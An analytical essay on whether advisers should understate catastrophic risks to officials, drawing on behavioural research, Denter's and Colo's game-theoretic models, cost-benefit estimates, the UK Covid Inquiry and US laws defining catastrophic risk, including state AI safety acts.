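The Yerkes-Dodson law is weak support for this argument. Weick acknowledged that other researchers had already amended and refined the law, and that studies of whether arousal narrows attention gave mixed results. The law is also hard to refute, because nobody can say beforehand how much alarm a particular minister can bear. If people do well under stress, a defender can say that they had not yet reached their peak, and if they do badly, that they had passed it.

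Weick asked whether his argument depended on emotional arousal. Someone who can't cure cancer might turn to making dying patients comfortable simply because that is possible. He preferred the emotional explanation, since people argue about social problems in emotional conditions, but he did not test the two explanations against each other. Advisers have a reason to describe a danger as smaller only if officials fail because they are too alarmed. If officials fail because the problem is too complicated, they need a smaller task, and hearing the full danger does them no harm.

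Weick's anecdotes illustrate the idea that smaller problems make action easier, but they do not settle whether it is true, because he chose them to fit. He took the Ruckelshaus story from an unpublished manuscript by Tom Peters, and it includes no comparison with an agency that began by attacking everything. He also cites the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team that won 59 of 60 games against teams with losing records but only 29 of 55 against teams with winning ones. Weick concludes that the Steelers became great by consistently winning the easy games. That may be right, but any strong team will mostly beat weak ones. He also wrongly attributes a strike by astronauts in December 1973 to Apollo 13, which flew in 1970.

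His evidence on whether small steps add up is better. A study of five DuPont rayon yarn factories traced falling production costs between 1929 and 1960. At one factory, the cost of a pound of rayon fell from 53.51 to 17.55 cents in 22 years. Minor technical changes, such as the introduction of forklift trucks, accounted for over two thirds of the reductions across the study. But ten to fifteen years after a major change, almost no minor changes improved anything, which suggests that the small steps may have depended on an earlier large one.

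Some protection against catastrophes can accumulate in this way. Each additional laboratory that can identify a new virus is useful even if the government never builds another. Other protection is worth little until it is complete. A levee with a gap in it lets in the flood, and a spacecraft that can travel only halfway to an asteroid cannot deflect it. Weick doubted that anyone could plan a series of small wins to achieve a major change, because each win alters the conditions for the next. The wins are usually scattered and share only a general direction. He notes that American feminists had more success removing sexist language from English than passing the Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution.

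Large measures can still be divided into smaller tasks, as the plan for a vaccine within 100 days shows. Someone then has to choose the tasks that the whole measure requires, even when other tasks would be easier to achieve.

### Denial and futility

Weick focused on how well people work on a problem, while Peter Sandman asks whether they will take it on at all. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, he describes two ways a frightening message can fail.

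The first is denial. When fear becomes unbearable, it can trip what Sandman calls an emotional circuit breaker. Women who are terrified of breast cancer may "not bother" to check for lumps. During the Cold War, many people underestimated the chance of nuclear war because they could not stand to think about it. Guilt and anger can have the same effect, so Sandman thinks climate campaigners provoke denial when they blame people's selfish way of life. Denial looks like apathy from the outside, and a campaigner who confuses the two will stress the danger even more and push the listener further into denial.

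The second is futility. A driver asked how to reduce the risk of a crash can suggest wearing a seat belt, slowing down and not driving late at night, but may have no answer when asked how to reduce the risk of an asteroid impact. People may also accept that a remedy exists but expect politics or human nature to block it. Psychologists call the belief that something effective can be done "efficacy" and the belief that one can do it oneself "self-efficacy". People without either belief may reasonably decide not to worry about a problem they can't solve, or they may find it too painful to think about. In either case, telling them how serious the problem is doesn't help.

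Denial and a sense of futility require different responses. An official who feels that action is futile needs something to do that they believe could help, and can hear the full danger along with it. The case for describing the danger as smaller is stronger when the official is in denial, because fear is then the obstacle. But an adviser would have to know that the official was in denial, because an official who was merely busy would take a milder description as a reason to keep ignoring the subject.

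Sandman would not generally advise calming people down either, because he thinks outrage makes them take precautions. His view is compatible with Weick's because they are talking about different stages. A minister may have to be worried before setting up a programme, while the officials who design it need to think clearly. Ministers can also feel unable to act, even with a department and a budget. One expert interviewed for a Johns Hopkins study said that policymakers put unlikely disasters "in the way-too-hard category" and work on something else.

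### Frightening people with and without a remedy

Psychologists call messages that try to change behaviour through fear "fear appeals". According to a textbook by Smith and Mackie, quoted in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (Denter, 2025), such a message must arouse the right amount of anxiety by showing what will happen if people don't change, and then offer an explicit course of action that removes the anxiety.

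*Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, a Johns Hopkins study (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019), reaches a similar conclusion. Citing earlier research, it reports that a definite plan and an explanation of why it works get people to prepare for disasters, while alarming statistics and gruesome pictures do not. It also cites studies in which frightening messages about climate change made people fatalistic and less engaged.

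Fear does sometimes work. Sandman thinks that the terrifying films of car crashes shown to American teenagers made them drive somewhat more safely. Drivers already know how to avoid a crash, which fits Weick's condition that alarm helps people who know what to do.

Most of this research concerns people protecting themselves or their households. A homeowner can buy supplies within days, but a minister has to persuade a treasury, and the fear may have passed by the time the money arrives. More importantly, evidence that adding a plan to a frightening message helps is not evidence that an adviser should leave out the worst outcomes. To test whether leaving them out helps, researchers would have to keep the plan the same and vary the size of the disaster described, as some experiments on climate messages do.

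### Voters who choose what to believe

Philipp Denter gives a more exact account of when people reject alarming news. In his model, politicians who know that climate change is severe may still do too little about it because they go along with voters' self-deception to win elections.

In the model, climate change is either mild or severe. Two candidates know which it is, and each proposes a weak or a strong policy. They care only about winning. The table shows the payoff to voters in each case. Denter sets voters' loss from an unnecessary strong policy at 1. Δ (delta) is the harm that severe climate change does even under the strong policy, and β (beta) is the extra harm if the government chooses the weak policy instead.

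| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is mild | 0 | −1 |
| Climate change is severe | −(Δ + β) | −Δ |

Let π be the probability that a voter gives to severe climate change. The strong policy avoids a loss of β with probability π and wastes 1 with probability 1 − π. The voter therefore prefers it if πβ > 1 − π, or equivalently if π > 1/(1 + β). If β is 3, the voter prefers the strong policy only if they think severe climate change is more than 25% likely. Denter assumes that voters start below this threshold and so need convincing.

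Each voter then receives alarming or reassuring news. Expecting a bad future also makes voters suffer in the present, so they choose how seriously to take the news. They can treat it as meaningless, as proof, or as anything in between, and they pick whatever makes the future look best.

Suppose a voter is certain that the strong policy is coming. The country will waste 1 if climate change is mild and lose Δ if it is severe. When Δ is greater than 1, it is more comfortable to believe that climate change is mild, so the voter dismisses alarming news as noise and accepts even slightly reassuring news as proof. A voter who expects the weak policy does the same. No voter becomes confident enough that climate change is severe to support the strong policy, so a candidate who proposed it would lose. Both candidates therefore propose the weak policy, even when they know it is wrong.

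When Δ is less than 1, voters can find it more comfortable to believe that climate change is severe, because the strong policy would then at least have a purpose. The outcome then depends on whether voters trust the government. Those who expect politicians to do the right thing can accept alarming news, vote accordingly and get the right policy. Those who expect the weak policy whatever happens will dismiss the news, and as a result they get the weak policy.

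Denter concludes that campaigners may do harm by presenting climate change as a catastrophe, because voters who hear that Δ is large will stop believing that the danger exists. This appears to support scaling down, but only to a problem that is "moderate" in the model's sense, which is stricter than the everyday one. The harm that remains after the right policy must be smaller than the loss from adopting that policy needlessly. Few real catastrophes would meet this condition. A severe pandemic, for example, would hurt even a well-prepared country far more than unused preparations would. An adviser who merely presented a terrible pandemic as a bad one would probably still be describing a catastrophe in the model's sense.

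The condition also doesn't limit the total harm of doing nothing, Δ + β, because β can be any size. A speaker can therefore describe an enormous disaster, provided that the right policy would prevent nearly all of it. However, this requires a lot of trust, because voters accept alarming news only if they believe that the chance of the strong policy is greater than (Δ + β)/(1 + β). With Δ at 0.5 and β at 1, they have to be more than 75% sure that the government will adopt it. If β rises to 9, they have to be more than 95% sure. In this respect the model supports the advice about efficacy, since people can face a terrible danger if they believe that someone will deal with it.

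Several changes to the assumptions weaken the pessimistic result. If the penalty for self-deception is large enough, voters read the news accurately and politicians respond to it. Candidates who care enough about the country's welfare may propose the right policy even when Δ is large, although each will still propose the weak one if they expect the other to. A candidate with a big enough lead in popularity can also risk proposing the right policy.

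The evidence for the model is thin. Denter compares 19 countries and finds that those with more trust in government tend to score better on an index of climate policy, by nearly half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of trust. Trust alone accounts for about 22% of the variation, and many other differences between countries such as Norway and Colombia could explain the pattern. The comparison also does not test the claim about rhetoric. Denter supports that claim with polls and search data. The share of Americans who cared "a great deal" about climate change rose from 36% in 2016 to 44% in 2018 and fell to 37% in 2023, while searches for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" became more common from about 2019. But a pandemic and a surge in inflation also came between the last two polls and could explain the fall.

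The model is about public speech. The politicians in it already know the truth, so a private briefing would change nothing, however it was worded. The model might explain why a well-informed minister does not act, but it gives no reason to tell that minister about a smaller disaster.

### "Pandemic" as a stand-in

The Johns Hopkins study gives the most direct advice on scaling down. Schoch-Spana and colleagues studied how to interest governments and others in "global catastrophic biological risks", biological events that could harm the human species as a whole or radically change the course of civilisation. In 2017 they interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries, in fields including medicine, security and the history of plagues. In 2018 they interviewed 20 more people, mostly well-known figures who had helped draw public attention to nuclear winter, bioterrorism or climate change.

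The main suggestion is to say "pandemic" instead of the full phrase, which interviewees found clumsy and hard to translate. One feared that listeners would roll their eyes at another prediction of the apocalypse. Some thought the phrase would sound like a preoccupation of rich countries, since it seems to leave out the diseases that already kill people in poor ones. Governments know the word "pandemic", and it gives them something definite to prepare for.

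Interviewees most often advised pointing out present benefits, such as better control of cholera and malaria. Several recommended talking about money, because a treasury minister thinks about jobs and growth and may not count health among the big risks. The researchers add that advocates should use "middle-of-the-road" scenarios, which are grave but manageable, because extreme ones can make people feel hopeless.

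A few interviewees objected. One compared preparing for ordinary outbreaks to preparing for a rainy day in Florida, which is little help against a hurricane. The same interviewee warned that if catastrophic risk came to seem routine, governments would not take it seriously or fund work on it. Another worried that people concentrate on certain diseases simply because they know them, and so overlook weapons that a state might develop.

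Whether "pandemic" is a good stand-in depends on what the government has to do. The experts thought that the response to an outbreak would be much the same whether the pathogen came from nature, an accident or an attack, since hospitals, tests and vaccines are useful in every case. But prevention depends on the source. Hygiene on pig and poultry farms can stop a new influenza virus from emerging, while preventing the release of an engineered pathogen takes laboratory security and stricter oversight of research. An official who hears "pandemic" and thinks of influenza may build a good response and neglect laboratory security. Schoch-Spana and colleagues warn against this bias. They recommend the word but say that speakers should use it to cover engineered pathogens too, which makes it an honest stand-in.

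Their history of nuclear winter fits less well with their advice to avoid extremes. In 1983 a group of scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that dust and smoke from a nuclear war could cool the Earth by 15°C or more, which made an already terrible danger sound much larger. One interviewee recalled that a 1989 presentation at the United Nations alarmed the delegates, particularly those from countries that would have taken no part in the war, because they realised their own people might starve. A smaller scenario would have given those delegates less reason to care. Another interviewee, from medicine and humanitarian work, disagreed and thought the public reacted more strongly to the idea of bombs falling on Boston or New York.

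Nuclear winter also came to public attention when a large disarmament movement was already telling people what to do about it. Experts on bioterrorism themselves described both the attack and some ways of dealing with it, a strategy they called "hurt 'em and heal 'em". In both cases people heard the frightening part along with a way to respond.

This advice comes from experienced people, but nobody has tested it on officials. Advocates may credit their wording for a success that had more to do with events. American policymakers, for example, were hard to convince about bioterrorism until someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001.

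### Keeping the danger and dividing the work

There are much better reasons to give officials a smaller task than to describe the danger as smaller. Limited attention, busy legislators, interruptions and a sense of futility are all reasons to give officials something definite that they can finish, but not to hide how bad the disaster could be. Denial and excessive arousal are reasons to hide it, but they apply to people who are already very frightened, and there is little sign that many ministers are. Denter's model falls between these two groups, because a speaker can meet its conditions by showing that most of the harm is avoidable.

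Weick's own account also gives a reason to mention the larger danger. Small wins add up only if they move in the same general direction, and somebody has to know that direction. An official who has heard only that the country needs a better laboratory will consider the job finished when the laboratory opens.

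## How the stated size of a risk shapes laws and budgets

Once officials decide to act on a risk, its stated size affects their response. Economists multiply the deaths a measure would prevent by a price per life and compare the result with the measure's cost. Emergency planners prepare for a scenario with a specified number of deaths. Legislators define how much harm counts as a catastrophe. A low number reduces the estimated benefits of a measure and limits what planners prepare for, but in a legal definition it makes the law cover more.

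### Pricing a smaller chance of death

Cost-benefit analysis has legal force in the United States, as Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down regulations that took too little account of the results.

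Agencies put a price on lives by estimating what people will pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so the "value of a statistical life" is $7 million. Economists ask people directly what they would pay or infer the amount from their behaviour, such as the extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

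Agencies normally use this method for hazards like traffic and pollution. Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

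They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and research on AI safety. The listed items come to about $320 billion over ten years, and they allow for up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about one eighteenth of the risk. The benefit to Americans is then

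Δp × s × N × V ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰

with these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Δp | Cut in the chance of catastrophe over the decade | 0.001 |
| s | Smallest share of people a catastrophe would kill (5 billion of 9 billion) | 5/9 |
| N | US population | 330 million |
| V | Value of a statistical life | $7 million |
| r | Yearly discount rate | 7% |

The first three inputs give about 181,500 American lives saved on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting, which counts future benefits for less than present ones, then reduces the total to $646 billion. This is over one and a half times the cost, even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. They used the lowest value of a life in the Department of Transportation's range and the highest discount rate that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use. They also assumed that the government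 would pay everything at the start and get the whole benefit at the end. With the inputs they think more reasonable (a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

### A different reason for the same risk

Shulman and Thornley are responding to longtermists, who are particularly concerned with making the long-term future go well. Longtermists often argue that governments should prevent extinction because it would rule out an enormous number of future lives. Many people don't accept that the absence of those lives would be a loss. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk, and no democratic government could keep up such a policy.

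The cost-benefit argument counts only deaths that governments already count, so it doesn't rely on a moral premise that officials may reject. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are alive now, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is enough to exceed the cost. The calculation still includes the 5 billion deaths, so an adviser who uses it still tells officials how large the catastrophe could be.

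If Shulman and Thornley are right, an adviser gives up little by making only the cost-benefit case for reducing catastrophic risk. They expect a government that followed cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that followed longtermism, because the best measures are largely the same and each further dollar achieves much less. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are one exception, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. They argue that governments should pay for refuges to the extent that citizens want to protect future generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

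A footnote in the same chapter comes closer to presenting a catastrophic risk as a smaller problem. It covers only pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package cost. An adviser could use this argument without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 would then stand in for something worse, which would be candid as long as the adviser also mentioned the worse possibility.

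### Objections to the calculation

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, a judgement that nobody can check against experience. With the cautious inputs, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points; with the higher value of a life and the lower discount rate, it does so at about 0.025. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.1 points a modest target, but a treasury economist might reasonably hesitate to spend $400 billion on that basis. The risk estimates are also uncertain. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI researchers' forecasts in one earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions. An honest guess could be too low as easily as too high, so this uncertainty does not particularly favour a smaller programme.

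Another difficulty is that a government can buy only part of the package. The package as a whole may pass the test while some of its measures fail, especially because their effects overlap. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a detection network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, but whichever came second would cut it by only a quarter of a point. A treasury that tested the measures one at a time, starting with the best, would probably stop before buying them all.

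The argument is also weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, so the same cut in global risk would save about a fifth as many of its citizens. If its government values a statistical life at about £2 million, the benefit is roughly £37 billion, against a cost of around £300 billion. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost, which would make more measures worthwhile for each of them. But countries often fail to agree on cost-sharing even when they would all gain.

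Finally, a favourable cost-benefit calculation may not interest the people who decide whether to act. Civil servants have to apply cost-benefit tests, but many ministers and voters find them dull or distasteful. Governments had not installed tsunami sirens around the Indian Ocean by 2004, even though the sirens would have passed Richard Posner's version of the test. Such an analysis is probably most useful once a minister is interested and the treasury asks what the money would buy.

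### What leaving out the tail costs

A simplified example shows how much an adviser may lose by describing only the smaller disaster. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real hazard. Suppose that a hazard can produce two events:

| Event | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
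| Both | – | – | 110,000 |

An adviser who leaves out the extreme event understates the expected loss by 91%, even though that event is one-tenth as likely as the moderate one.

Suppose also that a government which acts will spend in proportion to the loss it has heard about, and that every dollar saves the same number of lives. A government that hears the full risk then spends 11 times as much and saves 11 times as many people. If q is the chance that the government acts on the full message and p the chance that it acts on the smaller one, the smaller message does better only when

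p × 10,000 > q × 110,000, or p > 11q.

On these assumptions, the adviser should use the smaller message only if the government is at least about 11 times as likely to act on it as on the full one. If the chances are 60% for the smaller message and 5% for the full one, the smaller message is better, because 60% is 12 times 5%. Since no chance can be more than 100%, leaving out the extreme event can be the better choice only when the government has less than about a 9% chance of acting on the full message.

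The answer changes if one measure would stop both events and the government will buy either all of it or none. The measure then saves the same number of people whatever size of loss is stated, so the smaller message does better whenever it is even slightly more likely to persuade the government (p > q).

The smaller loss still has to be large enough to justify a measure's cost. If a measure would prevent a tenth of the deaths from either event, and each life is valued at $7 million, it is worth $7 billion a year to an official who has heard only about the moderate event and $77 billion to one who has heard about both. If it costs $5 billion a year, both officials should fund it. If it costs $30 billion, the first official has a good reason to refuse, because the adviser left out the extreme event. According to Shulman and Thornley, their pandemic measures cost little enough to be justified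 by the smaller loss alone.

Most real programmes lie between these cases, because extra spending usually helps, but by less and less. If the number of lives saved grew with the square root of spending, a budget 11 times as large would save about 3.3 times as many people, so a message describing the smaller risk would have to be 3.3 times as likely to succeed. The largest disasters may also account for a smaller share of expected deaths than in the example. In the simulations behind *Global health 2050*, pandemics that kill between 1 million and 25 million people account for at most 40% of expected deaths. If spending followed the stated loss and every dollar did equal good, an adviser who described only those pandemics would need to be at least 2.5 times as likely to get a response as one who described the full risk.

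### Two scenarios for a pandemic

Emergency planners often work from a scenario instead of an expected loss, and someone has to decide how bad the scenario should be. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* examines how Britain's reasonable worst-case scenarios, which leave out highly unlikely extremes, worked before 2020. A scenario had to be likely enough to pass a threshold and had to represent the consequences of similar events. Only two scenarios for human infectious diseases got into the national assessments:

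| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Planners took the figures in the last column from SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003 without causing a pandemic. In 2013 an expert committee had called an outbreak on that scale "likely" and warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The health department still relied on SARS alone, in effect replacing an unknown worst case with an estimate of about 200 deaths. The Inquiry calls this a significant error because it implied that a disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

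The scenarios also determined which countermeasures planners considered. Planners assumed that pandemic influenza would make half the population ill, so they prepared to cope with its effects and gave little thought to stopping it. They assumed that basic contact tracing would control the smaller outbreak. Nobody planned for a disease that could spread as widely as influenza but that governments might slow by tracing and isolating people. Emma Reed, an official whose responsibilities included pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

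This history only partly supports the view that governments prepare better when they hear about larger disasters. The influenza scenario was far deadlier than COVID-19 proved to be in Britain. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his first briefing described pandemic influenza as the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance each year and 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. He later criticised the assumption that nothing could reduce those deaths. The planning resembled the futility that Peter Sandman describes, since officials accepted the projected deaths without asking how to reduce them.

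Having a scenario for a risk also did not guarantee that there was a plan for it. Between 2008 and 2019, national risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan, received only interim plans from health agencies, and is not satisfied that a plan for the whole country ever existed.

Officials can also mistake a scenario for a forecast. Deirdre Hine raised this concern in 2010 after reviewing the response to swine flu. *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, published by Civil Service World, reports a related problem. Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government acted slowly in the early days of the COVID-19 outbreak because it focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was.

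Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a government cannot plan for everything and should build capabilities it can adapt quickly. Her staff lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios, and experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat. The Inquiry accepts that it made sense to plan for influenza and for a smaller outbreak, but says that SARS and the related disease MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Its criticism does not rest on hindsight alone, because the committee's warning dates from 2013.

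The Inquiry wants planners to use a range of scenarios, including some beyond the reasonable worst case, and to give less weight to likelihood. Plans would then leave out fewer extreme scenarios, but planners still have to consider likelihood, or they would face the endless list of improbable disasters that Jonathan Wiener warns about. The 2022 national assessment introduced more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, but the 2026 public register still uses reasonable worst cases.

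### Extinction and fifty deaths in law

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies.

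The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen other parts of government. Their first report to Congress was due by December 2023, with another due every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk. JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues (2023), in *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States*, welcomed the assessment as the first detailed analysis of such risks undertaken by a nation. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published an assessment for the department in October 2024, ten months after the deadline.

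Naming extinction therefore did not stop Congress from passing the Act, but it is hard to tell whether doing so helped, because the Act was a small part of the yearly defence bill, which members had many other reasons to support. The Act also asks for much less than Shulman and Thornley's package would, and it guarantees no funding.

Two state laws on AI set a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk. One of them, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version set the number at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus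 on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill.

New York's version has the same threshold as California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law referred to "critical harm" and started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's. The compromise adopted much of the California text but kept some of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

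The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts harm only if it comes from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

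| | Federal act of 2022 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide, or extinction | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who must act | Federal departments | Companies that develop advanced AI |
| Main duty | Assess the risk and report every ten years | Publish safety plans and report incidents |

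The figure of 50 deaths in these laws is a minimum, so an AI disaster that killed billions would also meet it, and the New York act explicitly covers a model that escapes human control. The laws may look like an extreme case of scaling down, because 50 deaths is one 200,000th of the lowest threshold that Sundaram and Mani list for a global catastrophe, but legislators brought more events within the law by lowering the figure from 100 to 50. In the British scenarios, by contrast, 200 deaths was the most that planners had to consider.

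The state laws put stricter duties on developers than the federal act does. This does not show that a lower threshold leads legislators to impose stricter duties, because the federal law instructs government departments about many hazards, while the state laws regulate companies in one industry. The vetoed California bill suggests that a bill's chances may depend more on how much it requires than on how it describes the danger.

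A law that applies at a low threshold of harm can still provide too little protection if its requirements and penalties don't increase with the harm. Under New York's act, a company whose model might kill 60 people and one whose model might kill billions must publish the same kinds of documents and face the same maximum fines. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act allows companies to set several tiers of danger in their plans but does not require them to.

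## How understating a risk affects trust

An adviser who gets a measure adopted by giving a low figure will probably need to persuade the same officials again. Critics of understating risks argue that if a disaster or a leaked document reveals that the danger was greater than the adviser said, officials will trust the adviser less and give the next warning less weight. This is plausible, but most catastrophic risks will not produce a disaster during an adviser's career. Officials who distrust an adviser's reassurances may also have good reason to heed that adviser's warnings.

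### One reassurance and one disaster

Suppose an official is 80% sure that an adviser is candid, and otherwise suspects a habit of understating risks. Candid advisers sometimes misjudge the evidence, so when a serious event is coming they still call the risk minor 10% of the time. Advisers who understate do so 80% of the time. The adviser calls a risk minor, and a serious event follows. Bayes' rule, which tells people how far new evidence should change a belief, puts the chance that the adviser is candid at

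(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 ÷ 0.24 = 1/3.

After one mistaken reassurance, the official's confidence that the adviser is candid falls from 80% to 33%, because an adviser who understates risks is eight times as likely to give such a reassurance as a candid one. A candid adviser who made an honest mistake loses just as much trust. A leaked memo in which the adviser privately gave a higher figure would reduce trust more, because candid advisers hardly ever write such memos.

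How much credibility the adviser's next message loses depends on what the official now believes about the adviser. Suppose the official thinks a new risk has a 20% chance of causing a serious event, and that candid advisers warn about 10% of the risks that never cause one. The table shows the official's estimate of that chance after the adviser's next message.

| The adviser's next message | At 80% confidence | At 33% confidence |
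|---|---|---|
| The risk is minor | 6% | 13–14% |
| The risk is serious (advisers who understate raise false alarms over 2% of harmless risks) | 69% | 70% |
| The risk is serious (they raise false alarms over 10%, like candid advisers) | 66% | 52% |

When an official discovers that an adviser has understated a risk, the adviser's reassurances lose much of their value. The adviser's warnings lose value only if the official thinks the adviser's statements have little to do with the evidence. If the official thinks the adviser simply plays everything down, a warning is as alarming as before. The critics' argument that understating a risk damages trust is therefore strongest against someone who does it to get a result, because an official who discovers this may expect the same person to exaggerate when that would work better.

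People may react more strongly to whether a report turns out to be accurate than they should under Bayes' rule. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants made reports and others judged how well informed the reporters were. The judges had trouble working out the reporters' strategies and overreacted to accuracy. But many reporters told the truth even when it wasn't in their interest, and were more honest than theory predicts.

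### If the event never comes

A disaster with a 1% yearly chance has a 90% chance of not happening in the next ten years, so an adviser who understates it will probably not be found out in that time. Suppose advisers who understate call 98% of harmless risks minor, and candid advisers call 90% of them minor. A reassurance followed by a quiet decade then lowers an official's confidence that the adviser is candid only from 80% to 79%. Economists who model repeated advice often assume that the truth comes out regularly. In Valsecchi's *Repeated Cheap-Talk Games of Common Interest between a Decision-Maker and an Expert* (2010), for example, the decision-maker can check the facts after each round. Jonathan Wiener points out that nobody can learn from experience of the rarest catastrophes, which means that officials can't use such experience to judge their advisers either.

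Fear of losing trust does little to deter an adviser from understating the risk of a single, very rare disaster, but it is a stronger deterrent for someone who advises on many. If an adviser understates twenty independent risks, each with a 1% yearly chance, there is an 87% chance that at least one will happen within ten years.

### Cassandra's curse

Advisers who have never made a false statement can also lose influence if listeners see that they have a motive to make one. Colo (2021) explains this with a mathematical model in *Cassandra's Curse*.

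The model has one expert and N people, or countries, who each decide how much greenhouse gas to emit. Each of them gains from their own emissions and suffers from everybody's. The expert knows ω (omega), which measures how harmful emissions are. The others know only that it lies between a mild value, a, and a severe one, b, and think every value in between equally likely. The expert sends them all a message that they can't check and that the expert loses nothing by sending. Game theorists call this cheap talk. The others then choose their emissions.

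Each person considers only the harm to themselves, while the expert wants the best outcome for the whole group. The expert would therefore like everyone to act as if the harm were multiplied by the number of people in the group. With ten people, an expert who knows that the harm is 1 would be happy for them to believe it is 10. People understand this temptation to exaggerate, so they discount what the expert tells them, even if it is true.

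A vague message might still get through, such as "the harm is above ω₀", where ω₀ is some dividing line. Listeners who believed it would expect a harm of (ω₀ + b)/2 on average. An expert who found the harm to be exactly at the line would want them to act as if it were Nω₀. If Nω₀ is at least as large as their expectation, this expert would always prefer the alarming message, and so would experts who knew that the harm was slightly below the line. The message is believable only if

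(ω₀ + b)/2 > Nω₀, which means ω₀ < b/(2N − 1).

The line must also be above a. No such line exists, and no information gets through, when

N ≥ ½(1 + b/a).

If the severe value is nine times the mild one, communication fails with five or more people. With 195 countries, the expert has no chance of being believed unless the severe value is more than 389 times the mild one. When harm rises no faster than the square of emissions, communication fails with as few as two people. When communication fails, listeners act on what they already believed. Colo calls this a second tragedy of the commons, because people who would have emitted too much anyway now also do so without the expert's information.

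Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, extend the model to many other forms of harm and benefit. They suggest that experts may succeed with a small group of political decision-makers where they would fail with the public. They also find that admitting a wide range of possible outcomes helps. A warning can be credible only if the expert might sometimes want to calm listeners, and a wide enough range makes this possible because listeners may then be more worried than even the expert would like.

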